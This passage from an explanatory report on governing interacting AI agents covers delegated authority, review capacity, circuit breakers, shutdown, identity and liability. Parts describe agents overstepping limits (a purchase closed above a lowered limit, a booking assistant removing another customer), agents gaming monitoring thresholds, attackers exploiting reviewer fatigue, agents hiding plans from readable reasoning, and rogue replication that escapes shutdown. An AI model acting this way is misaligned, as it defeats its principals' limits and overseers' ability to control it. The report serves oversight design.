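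According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready system can trace a chain of several delegations between companies back to the original person in a way that every service along the chain can verify. Part of the problem is that companies can use the same term for different permissions. If the buyer delegates permission to "book freight" and the carrier's software treats booking as including insurance, a program can't easily tell whether the permission has expanded.

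### Records from both sides

If the servers arrive late, an investigator has to match the order in the buyer's log to the booking in the carrier's log. This is possible only if both companies recorded the same task identifier and can recognise each other's agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions and that the federation keep a shared log in which any later alteration can be detected.

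A signature shows that the holder of a particular key committed to a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement can still be false. Suppose the carrier's system signs a record of collecting ten servers when the driver collected eight. The signature is valid, and it helps the buyer because the carrier can't later claim that it recorded eight. If the warehouse signed a record of eight, the investigator knows to examine the handover, but doesn't yet know which company is wrong. Matching records from the two companies are better evidence, provided that neither copied the other's figure.

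Signatures also don't reveal actions that nobody recorded. If the log entries are numbered, a deleted entry leaves a gap, but an action taken through an unlogged channel doesn't.

### The purchase that closed above the limit

A company can give its agents identities and permissions, keep logs, and still lose control of an agent. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent checks its spending limit of 20,000 dollars only once, before a negotiation begins. Maintenance problems then prolong the negotiation over several days, and the agent misses the buyer's decision to lower the limit to 10,000 dollars during that time.

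The agent never checked the limit again after a person lowered it in the company's permission system, and it closed the deal above the new limit. As far as that person could tell, lowering the limit had fixed the mistake.

Suppose the price was 14,000 dollars. The company, the supplier and the marketplace had several chances to prevent the purchase or undo it:

| Point | Safeguard | Likely result |
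|---|---|---|
| The company sets the limit | A second person confirms it | Catches the mistake if that person knows the budget |
| The company lowers the limit | The permission system interrupts the running agent | Works if the message gets through and the software acts on it |
| A supplier makes an offer | The agent checks its limit again | The agent bargains for a cheaper deal or gives up |
| The agent is about to order | Payment software checks the current limit | Blocks the order |
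| The agent is about to order | A person approves large purchases | Works if that person knows about the new limit |
| The supplier receives the order | The sales agent asks for proof of current authority | The supplier declines the order |
| The deal has closed | The marketplace allows a cooling-off period | The company cancels if it notices in time |

The check just before the order is the most valuable, because it works no matter why the agent's information is out of date. Ordinary software should make this check, since a language model instructed to check its limit may fail to do so after three days of bargaining. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) likewise calls for checking identity and delegated authority at every request.

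Even after an agent's authority to spend has been checked, its limit might change in the short gap before it places the order, or a second agent might spend from the same budget. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that closes this gap by verifying the authority and reserving the money before it issues a single-use credential. The reservation prevents a second agent from spending the same money.

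Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before committing. In this case, both would have confirmed 14,000 dollars, so the confirmation helps only if a person or program compares it with the limit.

The supplier has a reason to ask for proof of authority before it ships the servers, because it wants to avoid a dispute afterwards. But the buyer doesn't want to reveal its limit to a supplier that is still bargaining. The buyer's permission system could solve this by waiting until the price is fixed and then disclosing only whether the final order is within the limit.

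Ordinary tests may miss this weakness. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that current benchmarks mostly measure capability and neglect governance failures such as acting on outdated authority. A company could easily test for this weakness by lowering the limit halfway through a simulated negotiation.

### Why human review saturates

Having a person approve every purchase might be fine for one agent, but if the company has 50 agents that each take 40 consequential actions an hour, there are 2,000 actions an hour to review. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each can handle 30 an hour, so the company needs 67 reviewers. If software escalates only 2% of the actions to a person, 40 an hour remain and two reviewers are enough.

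The outcome now depends on which 2% the software picks. Say that two of the 2,000 actions each hour are harmful. A random selection would include a harmful action about once every 25 hours. If a good triage rule escalates 90% of the harmful actions and the reviewers reject 80% of those, the number that still get through each hour is

2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.56

That is roughly one every two hours. The reviewers miss 0.36 an hour and the rule misses 0.2, so in this example the company would gain more from giving its reviewers better information than from perfecting the rule.

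Reid and colleagues recommend that software handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, unusual, high-impact or directed outside the organisation. The rule shouldn't depend on the agent's own description of an action or its stated confidence, because the agent may be wrong about both. It also has to count related actions together, so that an agent can't avoid review by splitting a large purchase into smaller ones.

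It is hard to tell how much a triage rule misses, because random checks of the actions it lets through rarely find a harmful one. The two reviewers have time to check 20 extra cases an hour, and only 0.2 of the nearly 2,000 actions let through each hour are harmful, so they would find one about every 490 hours. Planting known errors among the escalated cases gives quicker evidence about the reviewers, and planting them before the rule is applied tests the rule too.

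Escalating more cases to a reviewer may not help. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. An automatic guard chose which of 125 difficult coding actions to escalate.

| Cases before fatigue | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard escalates everything |
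|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The miss rates are so high because the guard was poor at judging these cases. Turan acknowledges that the result follows largely from the assumed fatigue, so the table shows what could happen with a tired reviewer rather than measuring what does happen. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh.

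Turan also had three AI personas label the same actions, and they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. People may agree more or less, but a company should probably decide how much risk it accepts before it asks anyone to enforce a rule.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 routine actions.

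*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes automatically narrowing the agents' permissions or requiring a second approver when escalations surge. It also proposes recording each approval under a person's name. This discourages careless approval, but someone with 300 requests an hour still won't have time to read them.

When agents send reviewers more cases than they can handle, it is better to slow the agents down. If 70 cases an hour reach two reviewers who can together handle 60, after eight hours 80 cases are waiting and a new one takes 80 minutes to reach the front. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load in advance and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent, since someone who can only approve or comment isn't really in control.

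Reviewers can lose their skills if they only approve an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between tasks. It also recommends that nobody review work they would benefit from approving, which would rule out a sales manager approving discounts offered by an AI sales agent.

### Watching the whole population

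Reviewing actions one at a time can't reveal a problem that exists only in the total. If 30,000 household agents leave an electricity retailer in one evening, each switch looks like a sensible way to save money, so somebody has to count them all to see the problem. Reid and colleagues suggest that the operator of a shared environment look for prices that move together, bids that reinforce one another and sudden common shifts in demand. The operator can also map which agents influence which others.

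A fixed threshold may miss a gradual change. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend watching trends as well, especially in what groups of agents can do together. Suppose an operator plans to investigate any group that completes tasks that would take a person 40 hours. A group that goes from 5 hours to 10 to 20 in three months deserves attention before it reaches 40.

Monitoring is one of four layers in the proposal, alongside market rules, safety standards for individual agents and regulation. The layers protect best if they fail for different reasons, which is another argument against running the monitor on the same model as the agents.

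The operator also needs data from its members, who may not want to show competitors how they trade. They could report only totals, such as the number of orders per hour. Totals are enough to detect a sudden rush of orders but not to identify which agents started it.

Most alarms will probably be false if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor checks the market every minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal minutes. It would raise about 43 false alarms a month. If there is one real emergency a month, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the monitor catches it. Requiring two alarms in a row would eliminate almost all the false ones if they were independent, but one unusual minute often follows another, so the improvement would be smaller.

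### Circuit breakers

Because most alarms are false, the first response should cost little. Tiered circuit breakers start with mild measures and become stricter as the measurements get worse. Suppose a service that processes switches between electricity retailers normally handles 150 an hour. It could set the following tiers:

| Switches per hour | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
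| 500 | Alert a person | A few minutes of that person's time |
| 2,000 | Queue new requests and process them slowly | Some households start saving a day later |
| 10,000 | Pause all switches until a person restarts them | Nobody can leave an expensive retailer |

An organisation can also put circuit breakers on its own agents, limiting how many actions each takes per hour, how much it spends in total and how often it uses a tool. These limits work even if the rest of the market has none. Reid and colleagues caution that good thresholds are hard to set.

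Agents may learn to stay just below a threshold. For example, if a 5% weekly price rise triggers an investigation, a group of sellers could raise prices by 4.9% a week. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger conditions secret, but agents can still discover them by trial and error, since they notice when their requests slow down. Varying the threshold at random makes it harder to learn. Secrecy also makes it harder for members to tell whether the operator treats them all the same, so an independent auditor should be able to see the rules.

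Somebody might also trigger a circuit breaker on purpose. A retailer that has just raised its prices would benefit from a pause that keeps its customers from leaving, and could cause one by sending thousands of fake requests. The operator can guard against this by counting the separate principals behind the requests, if it can identify them.

A circuit breaker on one platform doesn't stop agents from moving to another. US stock exchanges halt together after a severe fall because common rules require it, but agent platforms have no such rules. According to Reid and colleagues, nobody has the authority to order a halt across platforms, and operators have no forum for arranging one. Operators also have good reason to hesitate, because they can expect many false alarms and it is unclear what legal protection they would have if they stopped other people's business.

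### Shutdown that reaches sub-agents

Stopping one agent may leave others running. Suppose a coordinating agent starts five sub-agents and each of them starts five more. If a person stops only the coordinator, the other 30 can keep running without supervision. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which each agent passes the stop signal on to the agents it started.

The signal may not arrive everywhere. If it fails independently on 2% of the 30 links, the chance that every link works is

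0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

So almost half of all shutdowns would leave at least one agent running. A safer design stops agents by default. Each sub-agent's permissions expire after, say, ten minutes unless the coordinator's software renews them, so an agent that misses the stop signal soon can't do anything. But a brief network fault can also stop healthy agents mid-task.

Some sub-agents serve more than one coordinator. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that handles this case. VERA cancels one link in the delegation graph and lets a shared agent keep working as long as another valid chain of authority reaches it. This avoids needless interruptions, but whoever ordered the shutdown must understand that the agent will still be running for someone else.

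Stopping every agent immediately can itself cause damage. If a purchasing agent has paid for servers but its sub-agent hasn't yet booked the delivery, an immediate stop leaves the servers in the supplier's warehouse. In less urgent cases, the software can refuse new tasks and finish or reverse the current ones. When agents are spreading malicious instructions, it is better to stop them immediately and repair the damage afterwards.

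A company can shut down only its own agents. It can ask a carrier to cancel a task, for example, but it can't switch off the carrier's agent. In the extreme case, which Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, an agent copies itself to computers its principal doesn't control and obtains the resources to keep running. A company can make this less likely by capping how much an agent can spend and how many copies of it can exist, but once it has happened, nobody has the authority to shut down every copy.

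### Reasoning and messages that people can read

A person has to understand what an agent is doing to decide whether to stop it. Current agents are easier to understand than they might have been because their models usually reason in ordinary language, which the agents also use to write to one another. The written reasoning doesn't always match what the model acts on, but Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best tools for noticing deception or a misunderstood task.

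Readable language is not always efficient. Two agents that arrange deliveries every day might shorten "collect ten servers from dock four at nine" to "10/4/9". The short form takes less computation and is perhaps less ambiguous to them, but an investigator needs to know the code to understand it. Developers face the same choice between efficiency and readability when they train models for performance. Reid and colleagues point to the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to produce reasoning that people can't follow. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

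One remedy is to require a readable summary with every message, but the summary might not match the message that the other agent acts on. For important actions, it is safer to have the receiving system act only on the readable version. If the carrier's software books a delivery only from a form with plain fields for the quantity, dock and time, a reviewer can check the booking whatever shorthand the agents used beforehand.

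This protects the record of what the agents did, but not of why they did it. Reid and colleagues' warning about training agents against a monitor also applies to reasoning, since an agent may learn to leave a forbidden plan out of its reasoning and still carry it out. One developer acting alone will find restraint hard to maintain if less readable models perform better and customers buy on performance.

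A task that passes through six agents leaves six logs, and a reviewer may understand each log without seeing how the group reached its decision. A diagram of which agent sent what to whom helps. Reid and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers by asking them to reconstruct finished tasks and identify where somebody could have intervened, then measuring how long they take and what they miss.

### Identity on the open web

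A company or federation can require every agent within it to have an identity, but agents can operate on the open web without one. The technical standards for portable credentials are mature, but a credential is useful only to the extent that counterparties trust its issuer, and Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer for agents.

They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to make secure connections to websites. It became nearly universal because it automated the process, but its standard certificates only confirm that the applicant controls a web address. A similar service for agents could do the same quickly and cheaply, but it wouldn't tell a buyer which company would answer for a bad delivery. Verifying that takes documents and paid human work.

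Cancelling a credential is also difficult. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a delegation credential that a human owner signs for a specific agent, with an expiry date and a way to revoke it early. Revocation helps only if the counterparty finds out about it. Without a central service that can reach everyone who might check the credential, a supplier could accept an agent's $20,000 spending limit long after the buyer reduced it to $10,000.

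Short-lived credentials limit the damage an agent can do with outdated authority. If credentials last 24 hours, an agent can keep using that authority for up to a day. If they last five minutes, each agent needs 288 renewals a day, so a million agents generate more than 3,300 renewals a second. That is feasible for a large service, but every agent then depends on it, and an outage of more than five minutes would leave them all without valid credentials. A sensible compromise is to let an agent browse with a long-lived credential and require a fresh one before it pays.

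In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Security researchers who examined Moltbook, the social network for agents, could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or almost 90 agents per person, according to Reid and colleagues. Running many agents is often legitimate, but it becomes a problem wherever a system treats each agent as a separate party. An owner could use fifty agents to praise another of its agents in a reputation system, to outvote honest agents, or to exceed a limit in total while each agent stays below it.

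The most direct defence is to link every agent to a verified principal and count principals instead of agents. A credential limited to one per person would do this for individuals, though people could rent theirs out and those without official documents might not get one. Companies are harder, because one owner can register several. Privacy would also suffer if every shop could see who is behind an agent. Cryptographic proofs can reduce this problem by letting an agent show that it has a valid credential without revealing the details, as Otsuka and colleagues describe. But a shop that can't link two visits can't tell whether they came from the same principal, so the system would need to let each shop recognise repeat visits without letting different shops link their records.

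## Who answers for what the agents do

Tracing an agent to a verified principal gives an injured party someone to contact, but it doesn't show that the principal should answer for the harm. People who ask who is responsible may want to know which agent caused the outcome, who authorised it, who is to blame or who must pay, and each of these questions can have a different answer for the same event.

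### Cause, authority, blame and payment

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), an intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

The assistant caused another customer to be removed from the gym's list. Its user wanted a booking, but apparently nobody authorised the assistant to remove anyone else. The assistant's developer might be to blame for setting loose limits, or the booking system's supplier for letting one customer's software change another's place. If the removed customer had paid in advance, the gym would probably owe them a refund whoever was to blame, because their contract is with the gym.

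When several agents work on a task, even the cause of an error can be hard to establish. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from four other countries, gives the example of planning, retrieval and execution agents that jointly approve a mistaken payment. Each agent handles part of the task, and their fragmented logs make it difficult to find the step that went wrong.

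*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, cites tests of how well AI can trace a failure to the agent and step that caused it. The best method identified the agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts took more than 30 hours to annotate the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. The tests date from 2025, so newer models would probably do better. But the investigators had the full logs, which two companies in a dispute may not share.

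A court doesn't always need to know the cause. It could order the gym to refund its customer without finding out why the assistant acted as it did.

### The responsibility gap

Blame raises a deeper problem, because sometimes nobody seems to deserve it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument for it goes like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they could have known that it might happen and could have influenced whether it did.
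2. Some harms result from many agents' actions, each of which was reasonable for its principal to allow.
3. In some of these cases, no principal could have foreseen the combined result or prevented it alone.
4. So nobody is responsible for those harms.

Suppose 30,000 household agents leave an electricity retailer in one evening, the retailer collapses, and its remaining customers lose their deposits. Each household reasonably wanted a cheaper tariff. None could know what the other households' agents would do that night, and no single household could have saved the retailer by staying. In an interview published by Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, the philosopher Christian List asks whether we should treat untraceable harms from AI like an avalanche, with nobody to blame and nobody liable.

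The claim that nobody could have known gets weaker with experience. After one retailer has collapsed this way, everyone in the market has reason to expect it to happen again. Nugteren similarly argues that as connecting agents becomes normal, it becomes harder for companies that sell AI systems to claim that the risks were unforeseeable.

The claim that nobody could have prevented the harm often holds only if we leave out whoever runs the shared environment. No household could have stopped the rush, but the service that processes the switches could have capped them. The claim is strongest on the open web, where there may be no such operator.

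Even if nobody is to blame for the collapse, that doesn't mean nobody should compensate the customers. A legislature could create a fund for them and charge every retailer a fee, without finding any retailer at fault.

### The problem of many hands

The responsibility gap resembles an older puzzle about governments and large organisations. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues apply the phrase to large populations of agents.

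The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap need different remedies. When many people contribute to a harm, there may be one culprit whom nobody can identify, or dozens of people who each deserve a little blame. Better records help in both cases. They don't resolve a true responsibility gap, because even a perfect record would only show that everyone acted reasonably.

AI agents complicate the old "problem of many hands" because some of the hands are now software. If ten officials each contribute to a bad decision, their shares of the blame can in principle add up to the whole. If agents replace eight of those officials, the shares of the remaining two may add up to much less, because an agent can't deserve blame in the way a person can. This is a reason to look beyond the people closest to the outcome to those who chose and connected the agents.

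Some apparent gaps in responsibility disappear once the people using the models are considered. Nugteren describes an experiment in which two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either alone. Neither broke its safety specification, and Nugteren attributes the failure solely to their interaction. But the original study is about adversaries who deliberately combine safe models to do harm. Such an adversary is plainly to blame, though it remains unclear how much the models' developers should have anticipated.

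### Duties assigned in advance

One way to close the responsibility gap is to decide, before anything goes wrong, who will answer for an outcome. The *Agentic AI addendum*, part of an Australian government standard, recommends making a human accountable for the outcomes of multi-agent systems, even when agents make decisions over several steps. It also calls for records that let a reviewer trace this accountability back to the agents' actions.

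This works because an official can neglect a duty without foreseeing the particular harm. A lifeguard who leaves the pool is to blame for a drowning even if no one could have predicted which swimmer would get into trouble. Similarly, a manager whose job is to monitor a group of agents can't excuse a failure by pointing out that each agent seemed to be working normally.

An organisation can make a manager accountable for its AI agents without giving that manager enough power over them. A manager who can't stop the agents, or has only five minutes a day to review their work, is mainly there to be dismissed if something goes wrong. To be fair, the assignment has to come with the authority, time and information to do the job. Someone must also have the authority to make the assignment. An employer can appoint a manager for its own agents, but nobody can appoint one for an unplanned interaction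 between two companies' agents.

### Liability without fault

The law can also impose strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm whether or not they did anything wrong. In many places it applies to dog owners. It suits agents because the victim doesn't have to prove which instruction or model caused the harm. It also gives the liable party a reason to look for precautions that a court might not think to require.

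The main objection is that a careful company can unfairly end up paying for an accident it could not have prevented. One answer is that the company, unlike the victim, profits from the activity and can spread the cost over its customers. This is convincing for a large marketplace but less so for a small shop that runs one agent.

In practice, strict liability also requires a defendant whom the victim can find and who has money. If an unknown party runs the agent through a company with no assets, a rule that the operator must pay does very little for the victim.

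### Treating the group as an agent

A third possibility is that the group itself is responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations really are agents, with goals and judgements that differ from those of their members. This can happen in a simple vote. Suppose three AI agents decide whether to buy from a supplier, and the rule is to buy only if it is reliable and its price is fair.

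| Voter | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Should we buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In this group of three, a majority accepts each condition for buying, but a majority also votes against the purchase. To be consistent, the group needs a procedure that overrides one of these votes. If it votes only on the conditions and buys when both pass, it makes a purchase that two of its members would have refused. The decision can then be attributed to the group in a way that it can't be attributed to most of its members.

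In the interview, List says that an agent must represent its environment, have goals and be able to interact with the environment to pursue them. A crowd flowing through a public space doesn't qualify, but a firm can. Corporate liability then fills some responsibility gaps, because a court can make the company pay even if no employee, manager or director is individually liable.

The 30,000 household agents wouldn't qualify as a single agent, because they have no common goal. A company's permanent team of agents, with a shared memory and a joint task, comes much closer. But that team already has an owner whom a court can hold liable, so calling the team an agent adds little.

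According to Franklin and Rachman, Argentina's government has considered a legal form for companies that AI agents run without human managers. Legal personhood might matter more for such companies. List asks how one would punish a group of agents. A court can take a corporation's assets, but such a group may not have any, and its creators could withdraw the profits and leave it with the debts. A legislature could require the group to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance. Without such a requirement, recognising the group as a legal person might widen the responsibility gap by giving people a way to avoid paying.

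### A loss of 100,000 dollars

The choice of rule affects what the parties do as well as who pays. Suppose a buyer's agent orders custom-built servers for $100,000 through a marketplace. The marketplace is busy and delivers the seller's confirmation an hour late. By then the buyer's agent has assumed its order got lost and sent it again. The seller's agent treats the repeat as a new order, and the seller builds a second batch that has no resale value. The buyer has paid for both batches and has lost the $100,000 it spent on the second.

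All three parties helped to cause the loss, and each could have prevented it. Say the marketplace has 300 buyers and 50 sellers, and three losses like this happen every year. Any one of the following checks would stop them:

| Party | Check | Yearly cost | Expected yearly loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each buyer | Ask about the order's status before sending it again | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Each seller | Ask before building an identical batch | $8,000 | $6,000 |
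| The marketplace | Hold identical orders until the buyer confirms them | $50,000 | $300,000 |

Under a fault rule, the party that failed to take reasonable care has to pay. A well-known American test, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, treats a missing precaution as careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. For a buyer, P × L is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 dollars a year, less than the 1,500 dollars that its check costs. The buyer was therefore not careless, and neither was the seller. Only the marketplace failed the test.

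Under this rule, the marketplace pays only if the law gives it a duty to look after its users' orders and its terms of use don't validly exclude that duty. Otherwise nobody is at fault and the buyer bears the loss. The buyer also has to prove that the confirmation was late, probably with logs that the marketplace holds. If only one buyer in ten can prove this, the marketplace expects to pay $30,000 a year, which is less than the check costs. A fault rule can therefore make the right party liable without changing its behaviour.

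Under role-based duties, the parties agree beforehand who must do what. Suppose the rules require sellers to ask about identical orders and the marketplace to hold them, and those that break a duty split the loss equally. If a seller and the marketplace both broke theirs, each pays $50,000. The marketplace expects to pay $150,000 a year, so it installs its check. A seller expects to pay $3,000 and would rather do that than spend $8,000 to comply.

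But the marketplace writes the rules, so it may well assign the whole duty to the sellers. Each seller then expects to pay $6,000 a year, which is still less than its check costs. So nobody installs a check even though everybody knows who is responsible, and three buyers a year still receive servers they don't want.

Under strict platform liability, the marketplace pays the full $100,000 for each loss. It expects to lose $300,000 a year, so it installs the check for $50,000, or about $167 per buyer. A buyer has to prove only that the loss happened on the platform.

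| Rule | Buyer bears | Seller bears | Marketplace bears | Who has reason to install a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, if the buyer can prove the marketplace's breach | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | The marketplace, if enough buyers can prove it |
| Fault, if the marketplace has no duty | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | Nobody |
| Duties on the seller and the marketplace | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | The marketplace |
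| Duty on the seller alone | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | Nobody |
| Strict platform liability | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | The marketplace |

But strict liability gives buyers less reason to be careful, and a dishonest buyer and seller could stage a duplicate order and share the compensation. Making the buyer bear the first $10,000 of any loss would reduce both problems. Strict liability might also lead the marketplace to exclude small sellers it considers risky, or to stop handling orders and only list sellers' contact details. Buyers' and sellers' agents would then deal with each other on the open web, with no platform to hold liable.

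The result also depends on the costs. If the buyer's check cost $100 instead of $1,500, all 300 buyers could install it for $30,000, and leaving the loss with them would make more sense. A good liability rule gives whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply a reason to do so. For failures that arise between agents, that party will often be the operator of the shared environment, but a legislature shouldn't assume it always is.

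### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that legislators defined AI by its functions so that they wouldn't have to update the definition for every new design.

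Different parts of the Act apply from different dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these stages:

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
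| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

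The same regulation added "Agentic AI" to a list of codes that describe what certification bodies are competent to assess. The entry doesn't define agents or give their operators any duties. More usefully, the regulation now lets authorities fine companies that break certain duties towards others in their supply chain. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the foundation that hosts the MCP and A2A protocols, explains that the provider of a high-risk system must have written agreements with its suppliers covering the information and technical help it needs to comply.

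Such duties apply between companies in a supply chain, but agents can also deal with each other when their companies aren't linked that way. The marketplace seller doesn't supply any part of the buyer's agent, so the two companies need no such agreement. Buying servers also isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so most of the Act's heavier duties wouldn't apply to either agent, even after 2027.

The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 partly cover groups of agents. According to Nugteren, they treat linked components that together influence a high-risk decision as one system, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into five harmless-looking agents. But the guidelines don't cover risks that emerge between separately controlled agents with no common high-risk purpose. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other systems,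 but each provider looks only at what its own system encounters.

The Act also doesn't settle who compensates whom, since it mainly works through duties and fines. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) extends no-fault liability to defective software, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it wouldn't help the company with the unwanted servers.

### Official guidance elsewhere

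In joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns each risk. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, released the non-binding guidance on 1 May.

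The guidance covers other organisations' agents mostly as a security threat. The agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't in it. That suits a company's internal systems, but a marketplace that wants new customers would have to let their agents register. A company's policy on accountability also binds only that company, so a buyer can't use its own policy to make a seller pay.

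Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance, not law. Nugteren reports that it recognises that interactions between agents create system-level risks, because one agent's mistake can quickly affect others. Two companies can use its advice when they write a contract, but the framework itself can't oblige either to compensate the other.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Common standards could make it easier to establish which agent did what, but somebody would still have to decide who pays for any harm.

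### Duties that nobody holds

Nugteren proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party can see. Model developers know how their models tend to behave with other agents, so they should document this and state where they haven't tested it. Suppliers and deployers see the actual setting and should do most of the testing there. The table extends this idea to the other parties and compares it with the position in the EU.

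| Party | What it is well placed to do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test how the model behaves with other agents and publish the limits | The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the riskiest models to evaluate collusion and miscoordination |
| Agent supplier | Test the complete agent and tell customers how to use it safely | Detailed duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
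| Deployer | Limit the agent's permissions, monitor it and appoint someone to answer for it | Duties to follow instructions and monitor high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| Platform | Set message formats, keep joint records and settle disputes | Depends largely on the platform's own terms |
| Standards body | Define common identifiers, logs and tests | Most of the EU's AI standards are unfinished |
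| Regulator | Investigate, compare reports and impose fines | Reporting rules mostly follow individual systems |
| **Nobody** | Assess the joint effects of separately run low-risk agents | No provider has this duty under the AI Act |
| **Nobody** | Lead an investigation that spans several providers | The AI Act sets up no joint procedure |
| **Nobody** | Find and correct harms that affect people outside the deal | No general route for complaints |

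Each of the missing duties requires information or authority from several organisations. A platform can perform some of them for its own users. It could assess how the agents on it affect one another, and its terms could require members to cooperate with an investigation. But it cannot compel a rival to hand over its logs. Competition authorities can partly address collusion on prices.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, suggests judging such arrangements by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach someone with the authority to put it right. The gym customer could at least complain to the gym. A job applicant rejected by 20 firms' agents for the same mistaken reason would have to complain to each firm, and each could truthfully reply that it had made only one decision. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with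 nobody able to settle disputes between them.

### Insurance

While these gaps remain, insurance can at least provide money to pay victims. A buyer with a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000 might pay a yearly premium of $1,300, with $1,000 covering the expected loss and $300 covering the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that charges less for purchases on marketplaces that hold identical orders gives marketplaces a reason to add this check, even if no law requires it. A legislature could also require operators of powerful agents to carry insurance, so that victims could still be compensated under strict liability when the company at fault has no assets.

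Insurers cope much better with independent losses than with simultaneous ones. If 300 insured buyers each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss, the insurer expects three claims a year, and in more than 99% of years it will receive at most eight, for a total of $800,000. If instead all the buyers' agents run on the same model and fail together once in a hundred years, the average yearly loss is still $300,000, but the insurer owes $30 million in the year they fail.

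An insurer that can't tell these two situations apart may exclude AI losses or cap what it pays. It would need to know which models its customers' agents use, and it could charge more when too many agents use the same one. Insurance also gives customers less reason to be careful, so insurers usually make them bear part of each loss.

### Procurement

When a company buys an agent, it can negotiate some of the missing duties into the contract without waiting for a regulator to impose them. It might require the supplier to give every running copy an identity, keep logs for a year, announce model updates in advance and help investigate failures that involve other companies' agents. The contract can also set out who pays for which losses.

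Nugteren notes that the AI Act gives deployers no framework for specifying how an agent should behave among other agents, and no standard way to check afterwards whether it did. She recommends that the EU publish templates for both. Templates would help small companies most, since they rarely have the expertise to write their own terms or the bargaining power to insist on them. If a large public buyer adopted the templates, suppliers might offer the same terms to everyone.

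A contract with an agent's supplier doesn't bind the other parties the agent deals with. The buyer can require its own agent to ask before repeating an order, but it can't require every seller's agent to detect duplicates. To get that protection, the buyer has to choose a marketplace whose rules also cover sellers.

### Incident reporting

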